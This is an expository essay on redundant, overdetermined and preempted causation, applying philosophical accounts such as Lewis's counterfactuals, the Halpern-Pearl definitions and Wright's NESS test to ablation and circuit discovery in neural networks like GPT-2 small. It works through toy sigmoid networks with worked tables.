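# Redundant, overdetermined and preempted causes among neural network components

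## Causes whose removal changes nothing

Redundant causation occurs when an event has more than one cause or would-be cause, each enough to bring it about without the others. It often arises in neural networks, where several parts may compute the same signal. This makes the usual way of finding out what a part does, removing it and seeing how the output changes, less reliable. OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 small has three attention heads (units that copy information from one word of a text to another) that write the right name when the model completes a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the model's score for "Mary" relative to "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29.

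The three heads had contributed much to the answer, but removing them did not change it because other heads then contributed more. Philosophers have argued over cases like this for half a century, mostly with stories about stones, bullets and bottles in which the effect would still occur without the cause.

### The simple test and Lewis's definition

A natural test of causation runs: c caused e if e would not have happened without c. Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, found this test already in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and gave it an exact form. Write O(c) for the proposition that the event c occurs. Then e depends causally on c when both of these conditionals are true:

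- if O(c) were true, O(e) would be true;
- if O(c) were false, O(e) would be false.

When c and e both happened, the upper conditional is automatically true, so dependence is only a matter of whether the lower one is true, that is, whether e would not have occurred if c had not. Philosophers call such conditionals counterfactuals and this relation counterfactual dependence. The two events must also be distinct, meaning that neither is part of the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), nobody can write "Larry" without writing "rr", but writing "rr" does not cause the writing of the name.

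The definition needs a way to determine what would have happened. Lewis compared possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. "If A were so, C would be so" is true when some world with both A and C resembles the actual world more closely than any world with A but not C. For a missing event c, this usually means keeping the past fixed until just before c, letting a small miracle (a local breach of the laws of nature) delete c, and then letting events follow the laws again. This rules out reasoning backwards from effect to cause. If a barometer had shown a higher reading, the air pressure would have been the same and the barometer would have been wrong.

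Lewis meant the analysis for particular events, such as one flash or one death, and not for generalisations such as "smoking causes cancer". He also wanted a broad notion of cause. Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* gives the example of a forest fire, where people name the lightning but leave out the oxygen and the dry wood, which are causes too. So the question about the three heads is whether they are among the causes of the answer, not whether anyone would single them out as *the* cause.

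Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation. He denied that causation requires it, because of redundancy.

### Suzy, Billy and the bottle

Philosophers draw redundant causes as neuron diagrams. A circle stands for a neuron that either fires or stays silent, an arrow for a signal that makes the next neuron fire, and a line ending in a dot for a signal that keeps the next neuron silent. Time runs from left to right. The "neurons" are a drawing convention and can represent any event that may or may not happen, such as a throw or a gunshot.

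In symmetric overdetermination, two causes act together and each would have been enough alone. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, the stones strike at the same instant, and either one would have shattered it. In the neuron diagram of this case, which Andreas and Günther (2022) also use, S (Suzy's throw) and B (Billy's throw) both fire, and each sends E (the shattering) a signal that is enough to make it fire. E still fires if either S or B is deleted, and fails to fire only if both are. By the deletion test, then, neither throw is a cause, although the shattering plainly had one. Lewis declined to discuss such cases because he lacked "firm naive opinions" about them. Some others count each throw as a cause, while some count only the pair.

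Early preemption is different, in that nearly everyone has a firm opinion. Suzy throws and her stone shatters the bottle. Billy is standing by with a stone of his own, and would have thrown it, with perfect aim, had Suzy not thrown hers. Suzy's throw caused the shattering and Billy's standing by did not, yet the bottle would have broken without Suzy. The diagram has two rows that meet at E:

- the upper row runs S → D → E, for Suzy's throw, her stone in flight and the shattering;
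- the lower row runs B → F → E, for Billy's readiness, his throw and the shattering;
- a line ending in a dot runs from S to F, so that F stays silent whenever S fires.

S, B, D and E fire, and F does not. Delete S, and nothing silences F any longer; F fires, and so does E.

Lewis's repair was to trace causation through intermediate events. If only D is deleted, S still silences F, so E receives no signal from either row and does not fire. E therefore depends on D, and D depends on S. Lewis called such a sequence a causal chain, and defined a cause of e as any event from which a causal chain leads to e. No chain leads from B, because F, the event that would have connected Billy to the shattering, never happened. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, give a variant in which Billy does throw and Suzy's stone knocks his aside in mid-flight.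 Their diagram has the same form, so in early preemption a backup may already be under way when something stops it.

If chains are enough for causation, as this repair assumes, then causes of causes are always causes, and some examples make that hard to accept. In Hall's best-known example, a hiker sees a boulder rolling towards him, ducks, and walks on. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking allowed him to continue his walk, but few people would say that the boulder caused him to continue it. Lewis accepted that conclusion and attributed the reluctance to a confusion between what boulders generally do and what this boulder did.

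Appealing to a chain of dependence between cause and effect does not repair the account in cases of late preemption. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw accurately at a bottle. Suzy's stone shatters it, and a moment later Billy's flies through the space where it stood. In a diagram, Suzy's row runs S → D → E, and Billy's row is one neuron longer, B → F → G → E, with no silencing lines. E can fire only once, as a bottle can shatter only once. S and B fire at step 1 and E fires at step 3, so Billy's signal has no effect when it reaches E at step 4. If either S or D (Suzy's stone in mid-air) is deleted, E still fires, at step 4. The shattering depends on no event between it and Suzy's throw, so there is no chain. Collins, in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, distinguishes early from late preemption by when the backup is cut off: at some time before the effect in early preemption, and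 only when the effect occurs in late preemption.

Without Suzy, the bottle would have shattered a step later. If a later shattering is a different event, then the actual one did depend on her, but Lewis rejected so strict a view of events. Suppose a poison kills more slowly on a full stomach, and the victim eats pudding before drinking it. On the strict view, the pudding would be a cause of the death, since this death, at this hour, would not have happened without it. In 2000 he tried a softer version, on which c causes e if changes in whether, when and how c happens would change whether, when and how e happens, or if a chain of such links joins them. He hoped it would also cover cases in which no causal process is cut off. For example, a major and a sergeant shout "Advance!" at the same moment, and the soldiers, who obey the senior officer, advance because of the major. Collins and others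 have since found counterexamples to the softer version too.

No account of causation is generally accepted. After surveying the literature, L. A. Paul and Ned Hall concluded in 2013 that there was as yet no reasonably successful analysis of it. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025) quote this conclusion in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models* and propose a definition that fits the 25 diagrams they tried, though they grant that it does not cover every causal scenario. Hall's response to the lack of agreement is that "cause" covers two relations, dependence and production, where production means one event bringing about another.

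### What a transformer computes

A neural network's weights are the numbers it multiplies by and adds in its calculations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed. The intermediate numbers the network computes for a given input are its activations. Language models such as GPT-2 small are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in the sequence through a stack of layers.

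That running vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back. Two sorts of component do the computing:

- An attention head works across positions. For each position it assigns weights to that position and the ones before it, mixes information from them in proportion, and adds the mixture to the stream. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) lists the three in the opening example, which researchers call name movers, as heads 6 and 9 of layer 9 and head 0 of layer 10, counting from zero.
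- An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron) works at each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple curve, and adds to the stream a vector of its own, scaled by the result.

After the last layer, the network rescales the final vector to a standard size and multiplies it by one more table of weights. This gives every token in the vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, which a final formula turns into a probability. The logit margin is the correct token's logit minus the logit of a named competitor. The values 2.57 and 2.29 are logit margins.

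The final vector in the residual stream is the starting vector plus the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP layers. A researcher can therefore remove one component's contribution without changing the others at that point in the stream. But later components read the altered stream and may compute something different, and the rescaling step can also change because it depends on the size of the whole sum.

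### Ablation, and two ways of measuring its effect

Ablation removes a component's contribution and puts something else in its place. Researchers use three replacements. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, which is simple but may leave later layers with a stream unlike any that occurred in training. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many inputs, which removes only the part specific to the present input. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on another input, such as a sentence with different names. The three methods can give different results. A similar choice arises in the stories, because imagining that Suzy doesn't throw means imagining her doing something else, such as standing still or throwing wide.

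Let m(x) be the logit margin on an input x, and let c ← c′ mean that the replacement c′ stands in for the output of component c. The total effect of c is the loss of margin when every later component is free to respond:

TE(c) = m(x) − m(x; c ← c′)

The direct effect is the loss when all the later components keep the outputs they had in the intact network:

DE(c) = m(x) − m(x; c ← c′, later components fixed at their values on x)

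A positive number means that the component raised the margin. With everything else fixed, including the scale s of the final rescaling, the margin is a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector. If u is the list of those weights, the direct effect DE(c) is u · (c − c′) / s. Given the replacement c′, a researcher can compute this from a single run of the network.

The total effect (TE) and direct effect (DE) of a component differ when it has a backup. In an invented network, component A adds 1 to the margin, and a later component B adds 0 while A is active and 1 when A is absent. If A is zeroed, B makes up the loss, so the total effect is 0. If B is also fixed at its original output of 0, the margin drops from 1 to 0, so the direct effect is 1. This is early preemption, with A as Suzy and B as Billy, and measuring the direct effect amounts to removing Suzy's throw while keeping Billy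 from throwing. The difference DE − TE is the amount that later components compensate for, which is self-repair. Several later accounts of causation, including those of Stephen Yablo, Judea Pearl and Christopher Hitchcock, also hold some facts fixed while changing others.

Direct effect does not reveal every redundant component, however, because it measures only what a component adds straight to the output. A head whose whole contribution passes through later components has a direct effect of 0, no matter how much they rely on it. If either of two such heads is enough to activate a later component, they overdetermine its activation, like two stones that strike together. The direct effect of each head and the effect of ablating it alone are then both 0, and only ablating both heads shows that they mattered.

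### Why networks suit the question

Nobody can rerun the world without Suzy's throw to see whether the bottle still breaks, so readers have to accept the story's stipulation about what would have happened. But a researcher studying a neural network has all the weights and so knows every equation exactly. The same input gives the same activations each time, apart from small rounding differences on some hardware, and the researcher can replace any activation, alone or with others, and compute what follows.

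An ablation is nearly the same as the small miracle in David Lewis's account of counterfactuals. Everything before the ablated component stays the same, the ablation breaks the network's equations at one point, and the equations hold again afterward. Lewis had to argue that the most similar worlds keep the past fixed, and Adam Elga replied in 2000 that in many cases they do not. Researchers working on a network can skip this dispute because the order of the layers determines what comes first, so a change in layer 9 cannot alter layer 3.

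Two people may agree on every activation and the result of every ablation but disagree about whether the name movers caused the answer "Mary", because they disagree about what counts as a cause. As Vervoort and Nikolaev point out, philosophers have usually tested definitions of causation against shared intuitions about cases involving stones and assassins, and almost nobody has intuitions about attention heads. Researchers can still use a network to check whether a definition gives an answer in a case that nobody invented to suit it, and whether that answer would change with some arbitrary detail of the set-up.

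Researchers can ablate any given set of heads in GPT-2 small, but its 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³ subsets, far too many to test, so a backup may stay hidden because no one has tried the right combination. Published effects are also usually averages over many prompts, whereas Lewis's definition applies to one event at a time. A head may be a cause on some sentences and idle on others, and researchers cannot tell from the average which sentences those are. Whether a head counts as a cause also depends on how the researcher describes the effect. If the effect is that the model scores "Mary" above the other name, then on average it does not depend on the three name movers, because without them a margin of 2.29 still favours "Mary". If the effect is a margin of exactly 2.57, it does depend on them, but also on nearly every other component that adds anything to the stream.

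## Two sufficient inputs in a toy network

The smallest network that shows the difficulty has two inputs and one output. Unit B multiplies each of two activations, a₁ and a₂, by a weight of 8, adds the results, subtracts 4, and passes the total through the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1:

B = σ(8(a₁ + a₂) − 4)

Suppose that both inputs equal 1. Zero ablation of one or both of them gives these outputs:

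| a₁ | a₂ | 8(a₁ + a₂) − 4 | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12 | 1.000 |
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.982 |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 0.018 |

Removing either input alone causes a drop of about 0.018, and removing both causes a drop of about 0.982. The two individual drops add up to less than 4% of the joint drop. B works as an OR gate, and researchers have reported connections of this kind in GPT-2 small.

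Measuring direct effects does not help here. Holding later components fixed reveals a backup that becomes active when the main component is removed, but neither of these inputs responds to the loss of the other, and nothing comes after B. Each input's direct effect therefore equals its total effect, 0.018. Both inputs are active, both signals reach B, and neither interferes with the other, so this is symmetric overdetermination, as when two stones hit a bottle at the same time.

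Theories of causation mostly deal with events that either happen or do not, so to apply them to B, we must first decide which outputs count as the event. We can call B "on" when its output is above 0.5 and ask what caused it to be on. With this threshold, B is on with either input or both, and off with neither.

### Neither input, or only the pair

On the simple test of dependence, neither input caused B to be on. If either input is removed alone, the output is 0.982 and B is still on. David Lewis's causal chains give the same answer, because the only thing between a₁ and the output is the amount a₁ adds to the total, and B stays on without that too.

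The test does find a cause when we delete both inputs at once. The output then falls to 0.018, so whether B is on depends on the pair, although it depends on neither input alone. Schaffer (2003), in *Overdetermining Causes*, uses "collectivism" for the view that only the pair is a cause and "individualism" for the view that each overdeterminer is a cause in its own right. He found philosophers on both sides, most of whom offered little argument beyond an intuition or a theory they already held.

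Lewis thought that a case about which people have no clear judgement cannot count for or against an account of causation, and that the account that does best on the clear cases should settle it. This is reasonable, but his accounts settled it in different ways. His account based on chains of dependence makes neither input a cause. In 1986 he proposed quasi-dependence, on which c causes e if a process joins them and, in most exact copies of that process elsewhere, e depends on c. Schaffer points out that this makes each overdeterminer a cause. In *Causation as Influence* (2004), Lewis instead favoured the softer account based on whether, when and how events happen. That also makes each input a cause, though barely, since lowering a₁ from 1 to 0.9 lowers B only from 0.999994 to 0.999986. The definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, requires a substantial range of changes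 to the cause, but only that some of the resulting versions of the effect differ, by any amount.

### Mackie's and Wright's tests

In an older approach, the philosopher J. L. Mackie described a cause as an INUS condition, an insufficient but non-redundant part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition. Suppose a₁ is 1, a₂ is not negative, and the weights and the constant have their actual values. Together these facts are sufficient for B to be on. The value of a₁ is not sufficient alone, since with a weight of 0 it would have no effect, and it is not redundant, since the other facts do not guarantee that B is on. The whole condition is unnecessary, because the same condition with a₁ and a₂ swapped would also turn B on. So a₁ being 1 is an INUS condition, and by the same reasoning so is a₂ being 1.

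On Schaffer's reading, Mackie's 1965 account does not count either input as a cause by itself, because it also requires a cause to be part of every minimal sufficient condition that actually obtains. Here two such conditions obtain, and each input is missing from the one that contains the other. Schaffer therefore lists Mackie among the collectivists.

The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test has no such extra requirement. Under the test, as Dyrkolbotn (2017) states it in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, something causes an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that together guarantee the outcome and would not do so without it. It doesn't matter whether other sets also suffice. The set containing a₁, the weights and the constant does not suffice without a₁, so a₁ is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is a₂. Lawyers have a practical reason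 to want this answer, because two wrongdoers would both go free if neither counted as a cause. A. M. Honoré, whom Schaffer quotes, observed that the law must establish each wrongdoer's responsibility separately unless they act in concert.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition, clause by clause

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined actual causes using structural models. In such a model, equations determine the values of some variables, and the rest get their values from outside the model. The values set from outside are called the context. An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and lets the other equations run, as ablation does in a network. In the toy network, the variables inside the model are a₁, a₂ and B, and in the context of interest both inputs are 1.

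Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, sets out three versions of the definition, from 2001, 2005 and 2015. In each of them, a variable or set of variables X having the value x is an actual cause of an effect φ when three clauses hold:

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in the actual situation.
- AC2: φ would have been false with a different value of X, under some permitted settings of the other variables.
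- AC3: X is minimal, so that no smaller part of it meets the first two clauses.

Under AC1, only things that happened can be causes. AC3 excludes unnecessary parts from a cause. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. The versions of the definition differ only in which settings AC2 permits.

The 2001 version divides the variables in the model into a set Z, which contains X, and a set W of the rest. AC2 then has two parts. Part (a) requires that φ is false for some alternative value x′ of X and some values w of W, which need not be the actual ones. Part (b) requires that with X back at x and W still at w, φ is true, and that it stays true when any of the variables in Z are held at their actual values. Without part (b), Billy's throw would count as a cause of the shattering even when Suzy's stone arrives first, because the bottle's breaking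 depends on Billy's throw if Suzy does not throw. Part (b) excludes his throw because the bottle stays whole if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and "Billy's stone hits the bottle" is held at its actual value, which is false.

The 2005 update strengthened part (b) to handle an example by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. One man loads a gun for a second man, who does not shoot, while a third loads and fires his own gun and kills a prisoner. The 2001 version makes the first man's loading a cause of the death, because the death depends on it in an imagined case where the second man shoots and the third does not. Under the update, φ must also stay true when only some of the variables in W take their imagined values. If only the third man's action changes, neither he nor the second man shoots and the prisoner lives, so the first man's loading is not a cause.

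Under both versions, a₁ is a cause of B's being on. Suppose W contains a₂, and a₂ is set to 0. With a₁ at 0, B is off at 0.018, which satisfies part (a). With a₁ at 1, B is on at 0.982 and stays on if a₂ returns to 1, which satisfies both forms of part (b). The same reasoning with the inputs exchanged shows that a₂ is also a cause.

Halpern's 2015 version simplifies AC2 by allowing other variables to be held fixed only at their actual values. This makes part (b) unnecessary, because holding variables at their actual values doesn't change the actual situation. In the toy network, a₂ can be held only at 1, and setting a₁ to 0 then leaves B on at 0.982. So a₁ = 1 is not a cause by itself. The conjunction "a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 1" is a cause, because setting both inputs to 0 turns B off and setting only one to 0 does not. Halpern calls each member of such a conjunction part of a cause, and thinks that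 what people ordinarily call causes are often these parts.

He also sees an advantage in the 2015 version. If B subtracts 12 instead of 4, the output is 0.982 with both inputs, 0.018 with one and almost 0 with none, so B is on only if both inputs are. The 2001 and 2005 versions make each input a cause in both networks. Under the 2015 version, each input is a cause in the second network but only part of one in the first. The 2015 version therefore distinguishes two structures that an engineer would want to tell apart.

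However, some things that count as part of a cause are doubtful causes. In one of Halpern's examples, an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee and a bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Most people would deny that the antidote caused the victim to survive. The earlier versions of the definition make it a cause. Under the 2015 version it is part of one, together with the assassin's decision, because the victim would have died if the assassin had used the poison and the bodyguard had not added the antidote. The toy network's a₁ has the same formal status. Halpern suggests excluding the antidote by considering how normal the imagined alternatives are, which requires information that the equations don't contain. For the toy network, this would mean deciding whether an input of 0 is a normal value.

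### Units between the inputs and the output

The 2015 verdict also depends on what lies between the inputs and B. Halpern's forest-fire example translates easily into a network with three hidden units between them. One is active if only a₁ is on, another if only a₂ is on, and the third if both are on. B is on if any of the three is active, so it responds to the inputs exactly as in the original network. In the actual situation, the third unit is active and the other two are silent. If those two are held silent, as they actually were, and a₁ is set to 0, the third unit also goes silent and B turns off. This makes a₁ a cause by itself under all three versions, and the same is true of a₂.

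In a further variant described by Halpern, B is on if a₁ is on or a single hidden unit is active, and that unit is active only when a₂ is on and a₁ is off. The outputs again match, but now a₁ alone is a cause, and a₂ is not even part of one. This is early preemption, because a₁ keeps the hidden unit inactive and so blocks the route from a₂ to B.

Halpern regards this sensitivity as a merit because someone who adds variables for the mechanism presumably cares about it. A trained network has hidden units whether or not the researcher is interested in them, but the researcher still chooses whether to treat each neuron, attention head or layer as a variable. Under this definition, that choice can make a component a cause rather than only part of one.

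Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had built a definition of causation on Wright's NESS test. Under this definition, a cause is always a single event rather than a conjunction. Halpern gave conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition of the time, and all the examples that he and Pearl had considered meet them. The verdict on two sufficient inputs therefore changed with the 2015 restriction to actual values.

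### Schaffer's case for individual causes

Schaffer gives four arguments that each overdeterminer is a cause, one of which is that each does what causes do. Someone who knows only that a stone is flying accurately at a window can predict that the window will break, and later explain why it broke. A harder throw would have broken the window more forcefully, and a court would blame the thrower. The toy network matches this only in part. Knowing that a₁ is 1 is enough to predict and explain that B is on, provided that a₂ is not negative. But raising a₁ from 1 to 1.1 raises the output by only about three millionths, so a₁ gives almost no control over B while a₂ is on. Nothing in the network corresponds to blame.

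D. H. Mellor, a collectivist, objected that causes must make their effects more probable, which an overdeterminer cannot do because the other one has already raised the probability to 1. Schaffer replies with a case of preemption in which a vandal with a weak arm throws and thereby stops a vandal with a strong arm from throwing. The weak throw breaks the window even though it lowers the chance that the window breaks, so causes need not raise probabilities. Louis Loeb thought two concepts were necessary. Someone who recalls an acquaintance's name just as a friend whispers it does remember it, so his earlier knowledge must be a cause of what he now knows. Loeb found it unclear, however, whether either of two assassins killed their victim. Schaffer answers that an unclear verdict is as compatible with individualism as with the alternative.

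Another argument for counting each input as a cause is that its process runs to completion. Nothing interrupts the path from either stone to the window, whereas something always cuts a preempted backup short. Many accounts of preemption that otherwise disagree use this difference to separate causes from backups, and Schaffer applies the same standard to overdetermination. In a network, a researcher can check this by reading the activations, and here each input's contribution of 8 arrives at B in full. Dyrkolbotn reaches a similar position with a "principle of presumption," under which a would-be cause counts as a cause unless some other variable, itself not a cause, shows that something blocked it. The toy network has no such variable. The drawback of relying on complete processes is that a path with a weight of 0.001 is just as complete as one with a weight of 8. Schaffer excludes trivial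 influences, such as the light reflected from a bystander, because they are inessential to the process, but he doesn't say how small a contribution must be to count as trivial.

Schaffer's argument from collective powers fits the toy network best. A collectivist has to explain what each stone does. If each does nothing, it is hard to see how the two together do anything. If each causes part of the shattering, that part is already enough for a shattering. In the network, each input adds 8 to unit B's total, and B is on whenever the total exceeds 4. All the pair's power comes from these two additions, either of which is enough to turn B on. A collectivist who accepts this arithmetic must maintain that contributing enough for an effect does not amount to causing it.

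The remaining argument is about how wording affects the number of causes people think of, which tends to be nine when they hear of nine riflemen and one when they hear of one firing squad. Schaffer attributes the reaction to the firing squad to the ordinary habit of mentioning one cause and leaving out the rest, and he thinks collectivists have no comparable explanation of the reaction to the riflemen. Interpretability researchers face the same choice of wording when they write of three heads or of "the name movers".

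The case for individual causes seems stronger to me for this network, mainly because of the argument from collective powers. But it relies on each input being clearly sufficient on its own, and sufficiency comes in degrees.

### Where redundancy shades into addition

Martin Bunzl argued in 1979 that overdetermination never really happens. When two stones break a window, he held, each affects exactly how it breaks, so without either one the window would have shattered slightly differently, and the stones are joint causes of the actual shattering. If the event is unit B's exact output of 0.999994, he is right, because neither input alone produces that number. *Essays on Overdetermination*, Sara Bernstein's doctoral dissertation, gives the usual definition of overdetermination as the requirement that each cause be sufficient for the effect "in the way that it occurs", and argues that this leaves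 the notion underspecified. Read strictly, the definition would mean that the toy network is not a case of overdetermination.

Schaffer replies that two wizards' spells, each enough to turn a prince into a frog at midnight, need not have a different effect together than either would alone. He also repeats Lewis's objection that such a strict view of events admits spurious causes, such as counting pudding eaten before a fatal poison as a cause of the death. Similarly, if a unit outputs exactly 1 above a threshold and exactly 0 below it, two inputs that are each enough to exceed the threshold are exactly redundant.

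Smooth units fall between exact redundancy and plain addition. Replace the weight 8 with an adjustable number k, and the constant 4 with k/2:

B = σ(k(a₁ + a₂) − k/2)

Larger values of k make the curve steeper. The two inputs' separate losses would sum to 100% of the joint loss if their effects were additive, and to 0% if the inputs were exactly redundant.

| k | Loss from removing one input | Loss from removing both | Separate losses as share of joint loss |
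|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.195 | 0.440 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.684 | 65% |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.878 | 27% |
| 8 | 0.018 | 0.982 | 4% |
| 16 | 0.0003 | 0.9997 | 0.07% |

The table has no sharp boundary between addition and redundancy. At k = 80, a computer using ordinary double-precision numbers stores the output as exactly 1 with either one input or two, but only because of rounding.

An all-or-nothing definition hides this gradation. For every positive k, B stays above the 0.5 cut-off with one input and falls below it with neither. Under the 2015 definition, each input is therefore only part of a cause both at k = 1, where removing one input lowers B nearly half as much as removing both, and at k = 16, where removing one barely lowers it. The classification does change with the cut-off. If k = 8 and B counts as on only above 0.99, both inputs are necessary, so each is a cause under all three versions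 of the definition, which agree whenever changing a single variable would change the effect.

Whether the two inputs look redundant depends on the scale as much as on the cut-off. The log-odds of B, ln(B/(1 − B)), are 8(a₁ + a₂) − 4, so each ablation lowers them by 8 and the joint ablation lowers them by 16. The effects add exactly on this scale, and the redundancy of unit B comes entirely from the flattening of the sigmoid near 1. The logit margin is also a log ratio, between the probabilities of two tokens. So when Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and the margin barely fell, the effect must have arisen before the network's final conversion of scores into probabilities.

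Unequal inputs raise a further problem, which Dyrkolbotn illustrates with a poisoning example. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose, and Julie gives him a whole one. Jane is a cause of his death under the 2001 and 2005 versions of the definition. Under the 2015 version she is not part of any cause, because changing what Julie did is enough to save him. If the sufficient sets list exact doses, the NESS test also excludes Jane, since every set contains Julie's full dose and so does not need Jane's. But "Julie gave at least half a dose" is also true, and a set containing only that fact about Julie does need Jane's half.

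If Jane gives 1% of a dose, it seems natural to disregard her. At 99% it does not, and there is no obvious place to draw a line between them. Dyrkolbotn counts a contribution of any size as a cause. Nearly every component of a transformer adds something to the residual stream, so on this definition nearly everything is a cause. The interesting question is then how much each component contributes, which can be measured with, for example, Shapley values or degrees of responsibility. Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, defends another possibility, that for some pairs of things there may be no fact about whether one caused the other, and applies it to symmetric overdetermination. If he is right, an analysis that finds no line has not necessarily failed.

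Dyrkolbotn also found that Jane's causal status can depend on an option that Julie did not take, which bears directly on ablation. If Julie's only alternative had been to give half a dose, changing her action alone would not have saved Bob, but changing both Jane's and Julie's actions would have. Under the 2015 definition, Jane then becomes part of a cause.

The same happens in unit B with a₁ = 1 and a₂ = 0.4. Zero ablation of a₁ gives 0.310 and turns B off, so a₁ is a cause and a₂ is not. Suppose the researcher instead uses mean ablation, and a₁ averages 0.4 over many inputs while a₂ averages 0. Replacing a₁ gives 0.917, replacing a₂ gives 0.982, and replacing both gives 0.310. B turns off only when both are replaced, so a₂ is now part of a cause, even though its value and the weights are the same. Such a verdict means little unless the researcher also reports the replacement values.

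We can sometimes base the cut-off, at least, on how later components use B's output. Suppose a unit C receives B's output and computes σ(1000(B − 0.99)). C is 0.99995 with both inputs on and 0.0003 with only one. The drop of 0.018 in B, which looked negligible, is enough to turn C off, so both inputs are necessary for C to be active. If C instead computes σ(1000(B − 0.5)), it stays at almost exactly 1 when either input is turned off, so the inputs are redundant. A network can contain both versions of C, and then the same two inputs are redundant causes of one event and jointly necessary causes of another.

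## Either-or connections in circuits found in GPT-2 small

Unit B is a made-up example, and a trained language model may contain nothing like it. If it does, the usual search method would miss it, as Mueller (2024) argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Researchers generally ablate components one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output by more than some threshold. If two neurons feed a third that works like B, removing either one has an effect below the threshold, so the researcher discards both. This can happen even when the two neurons do different jobs. One might detect geographical terms and the other political terms, and each would still mask the other's effect on a narrow set of questions about countries.

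Backups are easier to find, because a researcher can ablate the main component and then look for others that have begun to matter. When two causes act at once and either is enough, neither shows up in the initial search, so the researcher doesn't know which component to ablate first.

Mueller considered two replies. The first is that a fast search is worth missing a few components. He answered that networks may store some kinds of information redundantly more often than others, in which case the omissions would bias the findings. The second is that effects in a network come in degrees, so an all-or-nothing puzzle about causes does not apply. But researchers still make a yes-or-no decision about whether each component belongs in a circuit.

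He also granted that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thought that when several components push the same way, their effects usually add, and in that case each has a measurable effect of its own.

### Corrupting one part or restoring one part

Resample ablation runs the model on a clean prompt and replaces a component's output with the one it produces on a corrupted prompt. For the sentence about Mary and John, the corrupted prompt might replace the second "John" with "Alice", so that the prompt no longer favors "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and contrast it with denoising, which starts from the corrupted run and restores one component's clean output. Noising shows whether the answer needs a component when everything else is intact, and denoising shows whether the component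 is enough to restore the answer when everything else is corrupted.

They point out that the two procedures are not mirror images, and illustrate this with a component C that reads two others, A and B. Suppose C is active if either A or B is (an OR gate):

- In the clean run, A and B are both active. Corrupting A leaves B, which is enough, so the output stays the same. Corrupting B leaves A, with the same result. Noising therefore finds neither.
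- In the corrupted run, A and B are both inactive. Restoring A activates C, and so does restoring B. Denoising therefore finds both.

If C needs both A and B (an AND gate), corrupting either one in the clean run turns C off, so noising finds both. Restoring only one in the corrupted run leaves the other inactive and C off, so denoising finds neither.

We can calculate the sizes of these effects in the toy network by comparing unit B with two of its earlier variants, the one that subtracts 12 (an AND gate) and the one with k = 1 (nearly additive). Both inputs are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one.

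| Version of unit B | Clean output | Corrupted output | Drop from noising one input | Rise from denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: σ(8(a₁ + a₂) − 4) | 1.000 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.964 |
| AND: σ(8(a₁ + a₂) − 12) | 0.982 | 0.000 | 0.964 | 0.018 |
| Nearly additive: σ((a₁ + a₂) − 0.5) | 0.818 | 0.378 | 0.195 | 0.245 |

Noising one input is the simple test of whether the output depends on it. Denoising a₁ tests for dependence on a₁ while a₂ is held at a value it did not actually have, which Halpern's 2015 definition does not allow.

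Denoising also has a weakness, which is that restoring a component can be enough to bring back an answer that originates elsewhere. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron that responds to the two words together. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", because its clean output already reflects everything it read in the clean run.

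### How searches treat an OR gate

Researchers find circuits by patching across a whole network, often on edges rather than components. An edge from component A to component B is A's contribution to the input B receives from the residual stream. Corrupting that edge changes this contribution only for B, while all other components still receive A's clean output. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges.

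*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, a greedy search that works backwards from the output and corrupts one edge at a time. If the output barely changes, the edge stays corrupted for the rest of the search. Suppose an OR gate takes input from A₁ and A₂. Corrupting A₁'s edge first doesn't change the output, so ACDC removes it. Corrupting A₂'s edge then leaves the gate with no intact input, which changes the output, so ACDC keeps that edge. The circuit therefore includes only one of the two edges, whichever one ACDC tests last.

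Another method, Edge Pruning, trains a number for each edge to match the model's output with as few edges as possible. It also tends to keep only one OR edge, because a second adds to the count without improving the match. The starting values of the trained numbers determine which edge it keeps.

Gradient-based methods do worse and usually find neither input. Ablating components one at a time takes a separate run of the network for each, and DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test on a 1,024-token prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation, measured in the clean run. In the OR version of unit B, the slope at a₁ = a₂ = 1 is about 0.00005. The method would estimate the effect of removing a₁ as 0.00005, but the true effect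 is 0.018. For removing both inputs, the estimates sum to 0.0001, which is about ten thousand times too small.
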